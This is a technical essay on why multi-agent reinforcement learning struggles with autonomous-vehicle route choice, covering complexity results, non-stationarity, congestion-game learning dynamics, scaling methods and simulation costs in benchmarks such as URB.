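*The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes* (Bernstein, Givan and colleagues, 2002) proved that finite-horizon Dec-POMDPs are NEXP-complete, even with only two agents. This means they are among the hardest problems whose proposed solutions can be checked in exponential time. No algorithm can solve every Dec-POMDP in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem, but a single agent that sees the full state can compute its best policy in polynomial time.

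Much of the difficulty comes from the number of possible observation sequences. An agent with four actions and five possible observations has 4⁵ = 1,024 possible policies if it decides once. If it decides twice, its policy must assign an action to each of the five sequences of one observation and 25 sequences of two, which gives 4³⁰ possible policies, or about 10¹⁸.

If every agent decides once and at the same time, this growth disappears, and the problem is what game theorists call a Bayesian game. Chance determines the state and what each agent observes, each agent applies its policy πᵢ to its own observation, and the rewards follow. If the agents share a reward, this is a team decision problem, in which they choose their policies to maximise

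Σ P(s, o) R(s, π₁(o₁), …, πₙ(oₙ)),

where the sum runs over all states s and all combinations of observations o.

*On the Complexity of Decentralized Decision Making and Detection Problems* (Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1985) showed that the team problem is NP-hard even with two agents. No known polynomial-time algorithm solves every case, but one has not been ruled out, as it has for Dec-POMDPs.

In URB, vehicles choose routes in order of departure and later ones observe what earlier ones did, so it does not quite fit the simultaneous version. An early AV's choice takes up road space and also changes what later AVs observe. Team theorists call this a dynamic team, even though each member acts only once.

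What a vehicle observes determines how many situations its policy must cover. Suppose 100 vehicles share an origin and destination and have four routes. The last vehicle to choose has 4⁹⁹ possible observations, or about 4 × 10⁵⁹, if it observes each earlier choice separately, but 171,700 if it observes only how many cars took each route.

The NEXP result is weak evidence that route choice is harder than the standard benchmarks. It concerns exact solutions in the worst case, so it does not rule out good approximate policies for a particular city. It also assumes a shared reward, which selfish AVs do not have. Most importantly, the difficulty comes from long sequences of observations, which URB trips lack. StarCraft battles do have them, and algorithms still win most battles on many maps.

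### Whether better observations would help

Observations help more when traffic varies more. In the two-route example, suppose one AV shares the road with 99 humans who each independently take route A with probability 0.8. Without seeing any of their choices, the AV can average no better than 26 minutes. If it knew all 99 choices in advance, it would take A only on days when A was faster and would average about 25.7 minutes, saving roughly 18 seconds a trip. If it left in the middle and saw the first 50 choices, it would average about 25.8 minutes, saving roughly 12 seconds. Information would help more if many drivers changed their behaviour together, for example during school holidays.

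In the main URB experiment, Akman and colleagues set the random terms in the human model to zero, so each human takes the same route every day once learning stops. An AV's observation then changes only if AVs that departed earlier changed their routes. If the traffic simulation also repeats exactly, memorised routes are enough for a team of AVs, and better observations could only affect how quickly the AVs learn them.

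In their 2026 study of Ingolstadt and Provins, Psarou and colleagues draw the human drivers' routes at random from fixed probabilities. Observations could be useful in that setting, at least for AVs that depart after another vehicle with the same origin and destination.

No published study from the Kraków group appears to vary only the observation. Psarou and colleagues came closest in the two-route study, where they centralised IPPO and MAPPO in one set of runs. However, they also changed the algorithms' settings, including raising the learning rate tenfold, so the runs cannot isolate the effect of information. A clean test would train the same algorithm several times on the same network, first with a constant in place of the observation and then with progressively more traffic data.

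Some indirect evidence suggests that observations matter little in the small network. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* compares MAPPO and independent Q-learning with UCB, a simple method that tracks each route's average reward and gives a bonus to routes it has rarely tried. Standard UCB uses no observations. With selfish rewards and repeatable traffic, the average AV trip took 65.7 seconds with UCB, 64.1 with Q-learning and 62.0 with MAPPO. When the reward also included the delay an AV caused to all other drivers, the times were 57.9, 59.2 and 57.7 seconds. The methods differ in much more than their use of observations, but UCB was within 3.7 seconds of the fastest method in both cases.

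The URB results also make it unlikely that missing information explains the learning algorithms' poor scores. Akman and colleagues tested a rule that always picks the route that would be fastest on empty roads. In each of the three networks, AVs following this rule had shorter average trips than AVs using any of the four learning algorithms. The rule uses no information about current traffic, and an AV could learn it by ignoring its observation and always choosing the same route.

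The two-route study comes closer to identifying the cause. When Psarou and colleagues replaced one human driver with an AV, every algorithm they tested quickly found the best route. With ten AVs learning at once, most of the algorithms failed to settle on it, although the best choice was still the same route every day.

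## Vehicles that learn at the same time

In the run with one AV, the 21 human drivers repeat their choices, so each route takes about the same time every day and the AV needs only a few trips to compare the two routes. In the run with ten AVs, all ten learn at the same time, and each one keeps changing the travel times that the other nine learn from. This is called non-stationarity, which means that the result of the same choice drifts over time because other agents change their behaviour.

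For AV i, the expected reward of route a on day d is

Rᵢ(a, d) = −E[tᵢ(a, a₋ᵢ)],

where a₋ᵢ is the list of routes that all the other vehicles take, drawn from the policies they follow on that day. The roads and the travel-time function tᵢ stay the same throughout training. The expected reward still changes whenever another vehicle updates its policy, and what the AV learned on earlier trips goes out of date.

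The AV may also be slow to detect a change in travel times. Suppose all 100 drivers in the earlier example used route A for a while, and one AV learned that A takes 30 minutes. Then 60 of the drivers leave A, and the trip takes only 18 minutes. With a learning rate of 0.2, the AV needs two more trips on A to lower its estimate to 25.7 minutes, just below the 26 minutes for route B. But the AV now prefers B and takes A only when it explores. If it chooses at random on one day in ten, it takes A on one day in twenty, so it needs about 40 days to make those two trips, and the other drivers may have moved again by then.

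### When everyone replies to yesterday

Suppose every driver in the example knows yesterday's traffic and picks the route that would have been faster. On Monday, 70 cars use route A, which takes 24 minutes, while B takes 26. On Tuesday all 100 drivers therefore choose A, and the trip takes 30 minutes, so on Wednesday they all choose B. A single car on the empty route A would have needed 10.2 minutes that day, so on Thursday all 100 return to A. They keep switching routes every day, and their total travel time alternates between 3,000 and 2,600 minutes, compared with a steady 2,600 at the equilibrium.

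If the drivers switch routes one at a time, they reach an equilibrium. With all 100 cars on A, Rosenthal's potential Φ is 2,010. The first driver to leave cuts their trip from 30 minutes to 26 and lowers Φ by 4. The second cuts theirs from 29.8 minutes to 26 and lowers Φ by 3.8. After 20 such moves, 80 cars remain on A, both routes take 26 minutes, and Φ is at its minimum of 1,968. If all 100 drivers leave A on the same morning instead, Φ rises to its maximum of 2,600, even though each driver saves four minutes that day.

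Between these extremes, some drivers switch each day. If one in ten drivers on the slower route switches, the number of cars on A keeps fluctuating between about 72 and 82, and the travel time on A between 24.4 and 26.4 minutes. The swings are smaller when a smaller share of drivers switches.

### How fast drivers can adjust

Many learning algorithms shift probabilities gradually and do not jump to whichever route looked best yesterday. Theorists have studied this in congestion games with a simple rule called the multiplicative weights update. Each driver takes route A with probability p, compares the two travel times at the end of the day, and changes the odds of taking A to

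p′/(1 − p′) = [p/(1 − p)] · exp(−η(t_A − t_B)),

where η is the learning rate. With η = 0.1, the odds of taking A fall by about 10% for every minute by which A was slower.

If all 100 drivers follow this rule with the same p, about 100p of them take A. The difference in travel time is then 20p − 16 minutes, which is zero at the equilibrium, p = 0.8. Near the equilibrium, each day multiplies any small deviation by 1 − 3.2η. For η = 0.1 the factor is 0.68, so deviations shrink toward zero. From an even split, the number of cars on A rises to 65, 71 and 75 over the first three days and reaches 79 after a week.

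Above η = 0.625, the factor is below −1, and every correction leaves a larger error on the other side. At η = 0.7, the number of cars on A ends up alternating between 68 and 92. At η = 1.5, the rule has a three-day cycle of about 40, 100 and 100 cars. Li and Yorke proved in 1975 that a continuous rule of this kind with a three-step cycle is chaotic. Such a rule has cycles of every length, and infinitely many starting points whose histories keep approaching one another and separating again.

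This behaviour also occurs beyond the example. *Multiplicative Weights Update with Constant Step-Size in Congestion Games* (2017) proves that the exponential rule can cycle or become chaotic with two drivers and two routes. It also proves that a close relative of the rule, which multiplies each route's probability by 1 − ε × cost, converges to an equilibrium as long as that factor stays positive. In the 100-driver example, where the cost is a travel time of up to 30 minutes, ε would have to stay below 1/30.

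*Family of chaotic maps from game theory* (2018) extends the negative result to all congestion games with two players and two strategies, if the learning rate is large enough. Chotibut and colleagues, in *The route to chaos in routing games* (2019), restate it with the condition that the equilibrium is asymmetric. They then study infinitely many drivers, each a negligible share of the traffic. The calculation above treats the 100 cars the same way.

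The average over many days can look fine even when the drivers never settle. Over a full cycle the changes in the odds cancel out, so 20p − 16 averages zero and p averages 0.8. The drivers still lose time, because the average daily total is 2,600 minutes plus 2,000 times the variance of p. The total is 2,628 minutes for the two-day cycle and about 2,757 for the three-day cycle.

The price of anarchy, a common measure of selfish routing, divides the total travel time at equilibrium by the lowest possible total, so it leaves out these losses. In the example it is 2,600/2,280, or 1.14, but the same ratio for drivers in the three-day cycle is 1.21. Chotibut and colleagues examine when the price of anarchy is too optimistic in this way.

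By the same calculation, a learning rate that works well for a few vehicles can fail for a large fleet on the same road. Suppose that only n of the 100 drivers learn and the others keep their equilibrium proportions. The difference in travel time becomes n(p − 0.8)/5 minutes, and the learners settle only if η is below 62.5/n. This limit is 6.25 for 10 learners, about 1.56 for 40, and 0.625 for 100.

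None of this theory covers the experiments directly. The drivers in the theory learn how long both routes would have taken, whereas an AV learns only the travel time of the route it drove. The AVs also use neural networks, and their simulated streets are only approximately congestion games. The theory does show that simultaneous learners are not guaranteed to find an equilibrium, even though Rosenthal proved that one exists.

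### Ten AVs on two routes

Psarou and colleagues tested simultaneous learning in the small network with the yield sign. The 22 human drivers first settle on the short route, which is the better of the network's two equilibria. Trips average 53.1 seconds there, compared with 65.9 on the longer route. Ten of the drivers then become AVs, while the other 12 stay on the short route every day.

The ten AVs have two routes each, which gives 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possible joint actions. The follow-up study, *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning*, tested each one to see whether any AV could shorten its own trip by switching routes alone. At least one AV could in every case except the one where all ten took the short route. That joint action also gives the lowest total travel time.

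The equilibrium at 65.9 seconds requires the humans to take the longer route too, so the AVs cannot reach it while the humans keep their current routes. Selfish AVs that remain on the longer route have therefore failed to learn and have not reached this equilibrium.

The ten AVs trained for 8,000 episodes, or about 22 years of daily commuting, and only two of the seven algorithms converged:

| Algorithm | Training | Data it learns from | Converged with ten AVs |
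|---|---|---|---|
| IPPO | Independent | Recent days only | Yes |
| MAPPO | Centralised | Recent days only | Yes |
| IQL | Independent | Stored past days | No |
| Independent soft actor-critic | Independent | Stored past days | No |
| Multi-agent soft actor-critic | Centralised | Stored past days | No |
| VDN | Centralised | Stored past days | No |
| QMIX | Centralised | Stored past days | No |

Psarou and colleagues also varied the number of AVs to find where the failures begin. In their February 2025 text, they give the threshold as four AVs in one place and three to five (14% to 23% of the drivers) in another. A figure caption also mistakenly gives the equivalent of the 8,000 episodes as "over 20 days" instead of years. In another passage, they mistakenly describe the state with everyone on the longer route as the system optimum, although its average trip is 12.8 seconds longer.

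The number of AVs at which learning breaks down probably depends on the algorithm, its settings and the delay at the junction. Suppose the AVs have nearly learned the right route but still choose at random on one day in ten, so that each takes the longer route on 5% of days. For each of three AVs, at least one of the other two takes the longer route on about 10% of days. With five AVs this rises to 19% of days, and with ten to 37%, so the disturbance grows steadily, without a jump at four.

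While the AVs explore, they learn the best reply to a group that keeps making random choices, and cars on the short route keep having to give way. This disturbance is much larger early in training, when all ten AVs still choose between the two routes at random and, for each AV, an average of 4.5 of the other nine are on the longer route. But if the AVs stop exploring before their estimates are right, they may stay on the longer route for good.

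The failures in this network probably have a different cause from the swings in the 100-driver example. There, drivers who copy a good choice make it worse by crowding the route. In the network with the yield sign, the short route becomes more attractive as others join it, at least over part of the range. Switching to it lengthens a driver's trip when all the others are on the longer route, but shortens the trip when they are all on the short one. This makes the choice a coordination game, in which drivers benefit from choosing the same route. The experiment therefore shows that learners can disturb one another even without the overcrowding typical of traffic, but not how they would cope with that overcrowding.

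### Random traffic and shorter training

In the main two-route runs, the same route choices always produced the same travel times. Psarou reports that in later runs on the same network, where departure times varied, the AVs failed to reach the optimum even after extensive training. She attributes this to the randomness, but the same round of experiments also let human drivers adapt, which would disturb the AVs even without the randomness.

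Random departures may be especially difficult to handle in this network because they change the order in which cars reach the junction. An AV on the short route can arrive ahead of a car with priority one day and just behind it the next. Its travel time then differs quite a lot between the two days, even if no driver changes route.

A milder kind of randomness had little effect. The follow-up study trained selfish AVs for a few hundred episodes, first with repeatable traffic and then with a different random seed for the simulator each time. The test phase gave these average travel times in seconds:

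| Algorithm | AVs, repeatable | AVs, random | Humans, repeatable | Humans, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCB | 65.7 | 62.9 | 65.1 | 61.5 |
| MAPPO | 62.0 | 62.0 | 64.4 | 64.3 |
| IQL | 64.1 | 63.7 | 70.3 | 67.7 |

The times with random traffic are equal or slightly shorter. None of the three algorithms had reached the optimum with repeatable traffic either, so the randomness could do less to worsen their results.

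The human drivers in these runs always took the short route, and their trips lasted 61 to 71 seconds. When a different reward led the AVs to take the short route too, the human drivers' trips lasted about 51 seconds. With repeatable traffic and selfish IQL, the average trip across all 22 drivers took 67.5 seconds, slightly longer than the 65.9 seconds it would take if everyone used the longer route.

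MAPPO's result also depends heavily on training time, since it converged within the 8,000 episodes of the first study but not in the few hundred of the second. Psarou and colleagues treat both slow learning and outright failure as problems, because a fleet learning on real streets would inconvenience other drivers in the meantime. Slow learning would matter much less if the fleet could train in an accurate simulator, but they argue that no model of human route choice is accurate enough for that.

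Psarou and colleagues have broadened their claim. In the February 2025 abstract, they wrote that policies often fail to converge or need long training "even in trivial cases". In the 2026 abstract, they write that this happens "both in simplified and complex networks".

### What could explain the failures

One of the two explanations Psarou and colleagues offer for the failures is old data. IQL, VDN, QMIX and both versions of soft actor-critic are off-policy algorithms, which store past experience in a buffer and learn from it repeatedly. This saves training time in a stable environment, but when other vehicles are also learning, the buffer mixes days on which they behaved differently. In the 100-driver example, suppose that half of an AV's stored trips on route A are from earlier days, when 40 cars used the route and the trip took 18 minutes. The other half are recent, with 90 cars and a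 trip of 28 minutes. The average is 23 minutes, so the AV prefers A, although A now takes 28 minutes and B takes 26.

The results fit this explanation, since the two algorithms that learn only from recent days, IPPO and MAPPO, converged and all five that use stored data failed. But IPPO and MAPPO also limit how far one update can move the policy, and according to the theory of congestion games, smaller steps can let behavior settle instead of cycling. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because no algorithm in it has one of these features without the other. One could test them by shortening the buffer of IQL and, separately, relaxing the limit on policy updates in IPPO, leaving everything else unchanged.

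Old data cannot be the whole explanation. In the follow-up study, IQL came close to the optimum after several hundred episodes when the reward also included the delay an AV causes others. UCB failed with selfish rewards even though it has no neural network or replay buffer. But it averages all its past trips on a route, so early days with different traffic can mislead it in a similar way.

The other explanation is that researchers designed some of the algorithms, such as VDN and QMIX, for teams with a common goal, but the results don't fit it well. MAPPO is also a method for cooperative teams and it converged, whereas IQL and independent soft actor-critic train each vehicle alone and failed. A team reward is a noisy signal for a single AV because it includes the travel times of the nine others, which are also still learning. In this network, though, the selfish and common goals lead to the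 same joint action, so a shared reward does not give the AVs a different target.

Soft actor-critic may have a further handicap, because its bonus for randomness keeps the AVs exploring when the best joint action requires every AV to take the short route every day. If the bonus is large compared with the seconds an AV can save, the AVs will keep occasionally taking the longer route and holding up the others.

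Each algorithm's settings also matter, because learning rate, buffer size and the schedule for reducing exploration affect how quickly an AV changes its behaviour and how quickly it forgets. Psarou and colleagues adjusted the learning rate, using a much higher one in their centralised runs. The five failures are good evidence that standard algorithms can fail on an easy problem with plausible settings, but weaker evidence that they would fail whatever the settings.

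### Hundreds of learners in Ingolstadt

The October 2026 study of Ingolstadt is evidence that simultaneous learning does not always cause failure, even with far more than four learners. Psarou and colleagues used REINFORCE to train about 414 AVs there, each learning independently to minimize only its own travel time. After 10,000 training days, the AVs' trips were on average 3.7% shorter than before the switch, while the remaining human drivers' trips were 1.7% longer.

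The AVs could beat the human baseline and still have better routes available, so this result does not show that they reached an equilibrium. Psarou writes that in earlier Ingolstadt experiments the AVs did not converge to the optimal solution even after many episodes, and that travel times fluctuated during training. Both results can hold because the 2026 figures come from a test phase in which the AVs had stopped learning.

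The Ingolstadt drivers also interfere with each other less than one would expect from their number. Their trips start and end all over the city, so many AVs rarely meet on the same stretch of road, whereas all 22 drivers in the small network pass the same junction. In the formula for the 100-driver example, the limit on the learning rate depends on how strongly the learners' combined choices affect the difference in travel time between routes, so hundreds of AVs spread over a city may interfere with each other less than ten at one yield sign.

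Like IPPO and MAPPO, REINFORCE learns from recent trips and shifts probabilities gradually. Its success in Ingolstadt is consistent with the view that off-policy data contributed to the failures in the small network. Psarou and colleagues did not run an off-policy algorithm alongside it, so the comparison is indirect.

### Simultaneous learning in StarCraft

Agents in the standard benchmarks also learn at the same time, so non-stationarity alone does not distinguish route choice from them. A StarCraft team on the map 3s5z has eight learning units, and QMIX wins 92% of its battles there, but it failed with ten cars and two routes. The amount of experience may explain part of the difference. Ellis and colleagues trained for 10 million steps on SMACv2, which would cover more than 66,000 battles of at most 150 steps, compared with 8,000 days in the two-route experiment.

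Incentives differ too. StarCraft units share one reward, so a unit that learns to shoot better raises the whole team's reward. A selfish AV that discovers a fast side street gains from it only until others discover it too. The two-route network lacks this conflict because the best outcome for each AV there is also the best for all. Failures on that network are therefore more like a StarCraft team failing to learn than like AVs competing for a narrow street.

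## The number of joint choices and the price of simulating them

With ten AVs and two routes, a researcher can find the best joint action by simulating all 2¹⁰ = 1,024 of them. Each added vehicle multiplies that number by the number of routes. Researchers call this growth the curse of dimensionality. *Autonomous vehicles need social awareness to find optima in multi-agent reinforcement learning* also covers an experiment in the French town of Saint-Arnoult, where 111 drivers with three routes each have 3¹¹¹ joint actions, or about 9 × 10⁵². For 1,000 vehicles with four routes each, Psarou and colleagues give the number as 4¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰².

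These counts include human drivers, whose routes the AVs do not choose. Only ten of the 111 drivers in Saint-Arnoult were AVs, and they had 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint actions. URB's runs in the same town, with twice as many drivers, took about nine seconds per simulated day. At that speed, a computer could try all 59,049 joint actions in about six days. The 414 AVs in Ingolstadt have 4⁴¹⁴ joint actions, or about 10²⁴⁹, too many for any computer to try.

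StarCraft also has a large number of joint actions. If each of 27 units had only seven possible actions, the team would have nearly 10²³ joint actions at every step and about 10²²⁸² sequences of them in a 100-step battle. That is far more than 10⁶⁰², and algorithms still learn to win. The count matters mainly for methods that treat the whole joint action as a single choice. A vehicle that learns alone compares four routes, however many other vehicles there are.

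### Routes that nobody offers

A real street network has far more than four routes between two points. In a grid of 10 by 10 blocks, a driver going from one corner to the opposite corner has 184,756 shortest routes. In a grid of 20 by 20 blocks, the driver has about 138 billion. The Ingolstadt network has 850 junctions and other nodes, joined by 1,426 road links. URB's route generator samples only four routes for each pair of origin and destination.

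This makes learning much easier, but it can change the answer. Suppose the 100 drivers in the earlier example also had a route C that always takes 20 minutes. At equilibrium, 50 would take A and 50 would take C, for a total travel time of 2,000 minutes. If the generator left out C, the equilibrium total would be 2,600 minutes and the optimum 2,280, so even the optimum without C would be worse than the equilibrium with it.

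A reasonable route generator would be unlikely to omit a route that good. It could more easily omit a detour that saves time only when the main roads are full, or produce four routes that all cross the same bridge. In either case, an AV could learn which of its four routes is best even though the network contains a faster one.

### When vehicles are interchangeable

Suppose that 1,000 vehicles all make the same trip at the same time. It then makes no difference which vehicle takes which route, only how many take each one. The number of ways to split them among four routes is

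(1,003 × 1,002 × 1,001) / 6 = 167,668,501.

A learner does not need data on all of these splits either, because travel times usually change gradually with traffic. It can estimate how long a route takes with 210 cars from the times with 200 and 220.

Different origins and destinations remove most of this advantage. In Provins, 523 drivers have 517 different origin-destination pairs, so treating drivers on the same pair as interchangeable reduces the 10³¹⁵ joint actions by a factor of 17 to 137, depending on how many drivers share each pair. In Ingolstadt, where 1,035 drivers have 306 pairs, it reduces the number of joint actions from about 10⁶²³ to at most 10⁴²⁷. Different departure times make drivers even less interchangeable, since two neighbours who leave 20 minutes apart meet different traffic.

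Drivers who are not interchangeable still affect each other only through the roads they share. *Towards Scaling Reinforcement Learning to Massive Populations* (Makkar, Unger and colleagues, 2026) uses a routing game with 25 origin-destination pairs and 16 routes for each, or 400 combinations. The network has 56 roads, and the traffic on them determines every travel time. The paper's algorithm is not given this structure in advance and learns a short summary of the traffic from data. With neural networks of equal size and the same training budget, it predicted rewards better and found policies closer to equilibrium than methods that did not fully use the structure.

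Listing road loads instead of route loads shortens the description only when there are more routes than roads. With four routes per origin-destination pair, the Ingolstadt drivers have 1,224 routes on a network of 1,426 road links, so the list of road loads would be longer. It becomes the shorter list once drivers can use every route the network offers. If vehicles leave at different times, the simulation also needs separate loads for different times of day.

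### Where size hurts each algorithm

The input to MAPPO's central critic grows in proportion to the fleet, much more slowly than the number of joint actions. If each of 414 AVs contributed four numbers, the critic would have 1,656 inputs and, in a URB run, 6,000 training days to learn which ones matter. Akman and colleagues found that MAPPO learned less well as the fleet grew, and they suspect that the critic cannot handle so much information. They did not test this explanation, but one could do so by giving the critic a short summary of the traffic and leaving the rest of the algorithm unchanged.

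QMIX avoids searching through joint actions because each of the 414 AVs picks the best of its own four routes. The difficulty is in training the mixing network, which must learn to combine 414 individual values into one from a single team reward. Akman and colleagues saw QMIX's performance jump abruptly during training. Drawing on earlier research, they attribute this to changes in the mixing weights that give a different joint action the highest value, which shifts the expectations of all the AVs at once. Steep losses can follow when the algorithm chooses routes whose values it has overestimated.

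A team reward also becomes harder to interpret as the team grows. If the AVs' travel times varied independently, the random variation in their total would grow with the square root of the fleet's size, while the effect of one AV's choice would stay the same. An AV in a fleet of 414 would then need about 41 times as many days to detect that effect as one in a fleet of ten. Trips on the same road tend to lengthen together, which makes the total even noisier.

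An independent learner with a selfish reward has less of this noise. Suppose 40 of the 100 drivers in the two-route example are AVs that still choose at random. For each of them, the other 39 make the travel time on route A vary with a standard deviation of about 0.6 minutes, compared with 0.3 minutes in a fleet of ten. Averaging seven trips brings the error below half a minute about 95% of the time. In a larger city, most of the additional AVs drive on other roads and add little noise. The drift in travel times as other AVs learn is a bigger problem for independent learners than this random variation.

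Parameter sharing gives each learner more data. The AVs train one neural network instead of 414, and it receives each vehicle's origin, destination and departure time as inputs. Each simulated day then provides 414 trips to learn from, so 6,000 days provide about 2.5 million. Trips on the same day are not independent, because they share the same traffic. AVs with similar inputs also tend to choose similar routes, and they can congest an empty street if they all move to it. To spread the vehicles out, the shared policy has to randomise or receive inputs that differ enough between vehicles.

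### Learning the roads instead of the joint actions

In a congestion game, a learner can estimate the delay on each road for each number of cars. Ingolstadt's 1,426 links and 1,035 drivers give about 1.5 million such delays, compared with 10⁶²³ joint actions. *Learning in Congestion Games with Bandit Feedback* (Cui, Xiong and colleagues, 2022) uses these estimates in an algorithm called Nash-UCB. In each round, a central planner estimates the delays, lowers its estimates for rarely seen traffic levels so that drivers try them, computes an equilibrium and assigns the routes. It then updates its estimates from the delays observed.

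The number of rounds such a method needs depends on what the drivers observe. With bandit feedback, a driver learns only the total travel time of the trip, as a selfish AV in URB does. With semi-bandit feedback, the driver learns the delay on each road of the route. In the table below, n is the number of drivers, F the number of roads, Aᵢ the number of routes open to driver i, and ε the most any driver could still gain by changing only their own route. The expressions leave out constant factors.

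| Method | Feedback | Rounds needed | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nash-VI, a general method for games | Bandit | A₁ × … × Aₙ × F/ε² | Central planner |
| Independent projected policy gradient | Bandit | n × F × (largest Aᵢ)/ε⁶ | Each driver |
| Nash-UCB | Semi-bandit | n × F²/ε² | Central planner |
| Nash-UCB | Bandit | n² × F³/ε² | Central planner |
| Frank–Wolfe with exploration | Bandit | n¹² × F¹²/ε⁶ | Each driver |

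Only the first method depends on the number of joint actions. Independent policy gradient, a relative of the REINFORCE algorithm used in Ingolstadt, depends instead on the number of routes, which can be extremely large in a full network. Cui and colleagues' two methods, Nash-UCB and Frank–Wolfe with exploration, remove this dependence too. That improvement matters little when each driver has only four routes, as in URB.

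Polynomial growth can still be far too fast. For Ingolstadt, n² × F³ is about 3 × 10¹⁵ rounds, even if ε is as large as the greatest possible delay on one road. This is a worst-case upper limit, so learning may be much quicker in practice, but there is no guarantee that 10,000 training days are enough. Cui and colleagues prove that the largest gain any driver could make by switching, averaged over all rounds, shrinks towards zero. In the long run, the drivers are therefore close to equilibrium in most rounds, though any particular round may be far from it.

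*Polynomial Convergence of Bandit No-Regret Dynamics in Congestion Games* (Dadi, Panageas and colleagues, 2024) added a guarantee for the individual driver. Over time, a driver who uses its algorithm does nearly as well as with the best fixed route, whatever the others do. If all drivers use it, their strategies also approach an equilibrium. The upper bound on the number of rounds needed grows as n^13.5, where n is the number of drivers, so doubling n multiplies the bound by more than 11,000.

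A fleet on real streets needs its current policies to be good, not just its best day or its long-run average. *Last-Iterate Equilibrium Learning in Symmetric Congestion Games under Semi-Bandit Feedback* (Michou, Kontalexi and Fotakis, 2026) proves that under the policies in use after t days, a driver's expected gain from being the only one to switch is at most a constant times t^(−1/3). Halving this bound takes eight times as many days, and the bound does not depend on the number of routes. The algorithm adds a penalty that pulls each driver's route probabilities towards the average of all drivers, which each driver estimates from the number of cars on the roads they used.

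The proof requires that all drivers have the same set of routes, know how many drivers there are, and observe the delay and the number of cars on every road they take. Delays must also rise with every added car. Provins is far from meeting the first condition because its drivers travel between 517 different origin-destination pairs.

The penalty causes another problem in mixed traffic. Michou and colleagues give the example of two drivers and two roads, where a road takes one minute with one car and two minutes with two. If one driver never learns and always takes the first road, the other should always take the second. Their algorithm instead keeps choosing the first road part of the time, because the penalty pulls the learner towards the driver who never changes. AVs among human drivers with fixed habits would be pulled in the same way unless they could count only the other AVs. Michou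 and colleagues suggest dropping the penalty when a driver's losses grow too large.

### Replacing the crowd with an average

Mean-field methods replace many individual players with a distribution. Each driver responds to the share of traffic on each road, and no single driver can change that share. Traffic planners have long used similar simplifications. According to *Markov Population Potential Game* (2026), most classic traffic assignment models fit the related framework of population games.

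Under a mean-field policy in the two-route example, each driver takes route A with probability 0.8. With 100 drivers, the number of cars on A has a standard deviation of four, and the travel time has a standard deviation of 0.8 minutes. With 10,000 drivers on roads 100 times as wide, the standard deviation of the travel time falls to 0.08 minutes. The error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of drivers.

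*Solving N-player dynamic routing games with congestion* (Cabannes, Laurière and colleagues, 2021) tested the method on small networks. Its policy was almost an equilibrium for the real, finite game when there were more than 20 drivers on a two-road network, or more than 30 on a five-road network. Computation time did not depend on the number of drivers, whereas it grew exponentially with that number for the method that tracked every driver.

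They then applied it to 14,000 vehicles on the Sioux Falls network, a standard test case with 76 links. The vehicles all left at the same moment and made only two kinds of trip, half going from one node to another and half going the opposite way. After 100 iterations, a driver could still save an average of 1.55 time units on a trip of about 27, or nearly 6%. This figure is for the mean-field model, because the game with 14,000 separate players was too large to check.

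The method saves effort when there are far fewer possible situations than players. In Cabannes and colleagues' model, a vehicle's situation includes its current link, its destination and the time before it can leave the link. Provins has 4,216 links and 523 drivers, so the links alone outnumber the drivers by about eight to one.

Yardim and He (2024), in *Exploiting Approximate Symmetry for Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, show that when players are only roughly alike, the error of the mean-field solution is at most of the order of 1/√N + α + β. Here N is the number of players, α measures how differently their situations develop, and β measures how much their rewards differ. They report strong improvements on benchmarks with thousands of agents. But adding players reduces only the first term, and β can be large when drivers have different destinations. Sorting players into types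 helps if there are far fewer types than players. Csömör meets this condition, with 1,200 drivers on four origin-destination pairs, but Provins does not.

### What a simulated day costs

Akman and colleagues published computing times for four of their URB runs. Dividing them by the number of simulated days gives the cost of one episode:

| Network | Drivers | Method | Days | Hours | Seconds per day |
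|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Saint-Arnoult | 222 | QMIX | 6,200 | 15.5 | 9 |
| Provins | 523 | QMIX | 6,200 | 44 | 26 |
| Ingolstadt | 1,035 | QMIX | 6,200 | 152.5 | 89 |
| Ingolstadt | 1,035 | Fastest route on empty roads | 500 | 4.25 | 31 |

Ingolstadt has 4.7 times as many drivers as Saint-Arnoult, and its run took almost ten times as long. All the experiments in the URB paper took about 4,000 hours, and preliminary tests and errors may have doubled that. To keep these times manageable, Akman and colleagues simulated only half an hour of morning traffic. MARL algorithms often need millions of episodes, and a million episodes of QMIX training in Ingolstadt would take 2.8 years at this speed. In a city where one episode takes an hour, even 6,000 episodes would take 250 days.

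The last row of the table suggests that SUMO accounts for only part of the running time. The AVs do not learn under the fixed rule, so its 31 seconds are mostly simulation. QMIX took 89 seconds on the same network, which leaves about 58 seconds, or two thirds of the time, for training and related work. Some of the difference may come from heavier congestion, since vehicles that stay on the road longer take longer to simulate. But if the split is roughly right, even an infinitely fast simulator would only reduce the QMIX run from 152.5 hours to about 100.

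SUMO uses a single processor core, so researchers can run several copies at once. This shortens the wait without reducing the total computation. Rewards that penalize an AV for the delay it causes need far more simulations, because they compare each day with versions of it in which one AV is missing.

### Faster simulators and what they leave out

Traffic models differ in how much detail they include. URB uses SUMO as a microscopic model, which simulates each vehicle's interactions with the vehicles around it. A mesoscopic model also tracks individual vehicles, but calculates each one's delay from the number of vehicles on its stretch of road, or link. A macroscopic model tracks only flows. Cabannes and colleagues used a mesoscopic model that sets a vehicle's travel time on a link when the vehicle enters it. They left modeling queues that spill back from one link to the next for future work.

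In the two-route network, for example, a model that calculates the delay on each road only from the traffic on that road would leave out the time cars lose by giving way at the yield sign. It would therefore miss the second equilibrium and much of what made the network difficult for the ten AVs. The same simplification would probably do less harm on a motorway with few junctions.

Another option is to train a neural network to predict travel times from route choices and let the AVs learn from its predictions. The 800,000 joint actions that Psarou and colleagues simulated for Ingolstadt could serve as training data, although they ran those simulations for another purpose. At 31 seconds each, simulating that many joint actions would take a single processor more than nine months, so the network would be worth training only if many experiments used it.

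The network's travel-time predictions would be least reliable where the AVs change traffic most. Makkar and colleagues describe this problem for policies learned from recorded data, because a new policy produces different traffic from the earlier policies that were recorded. If the records for route A include only days with 70 to 90 cars, they do not directly show that the trip takes 18 minutes with 40 cars. A learner may also prefer routes whose travel times the network underestimates. Makkar and colleagues address these problems by judging a policy cautiously and its alternatives generously, but their guarantee holds only if the data cover enough of the relevant traffic.

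A learned simulator's predictions would also have to be precise. Selfish AVs in Ingolstadt shortened their trips by 3.7%, or about nine seconds on a four-minute trip. If the simulator's errors differed between routes by more than nine seconds, they could hide the whole gain.

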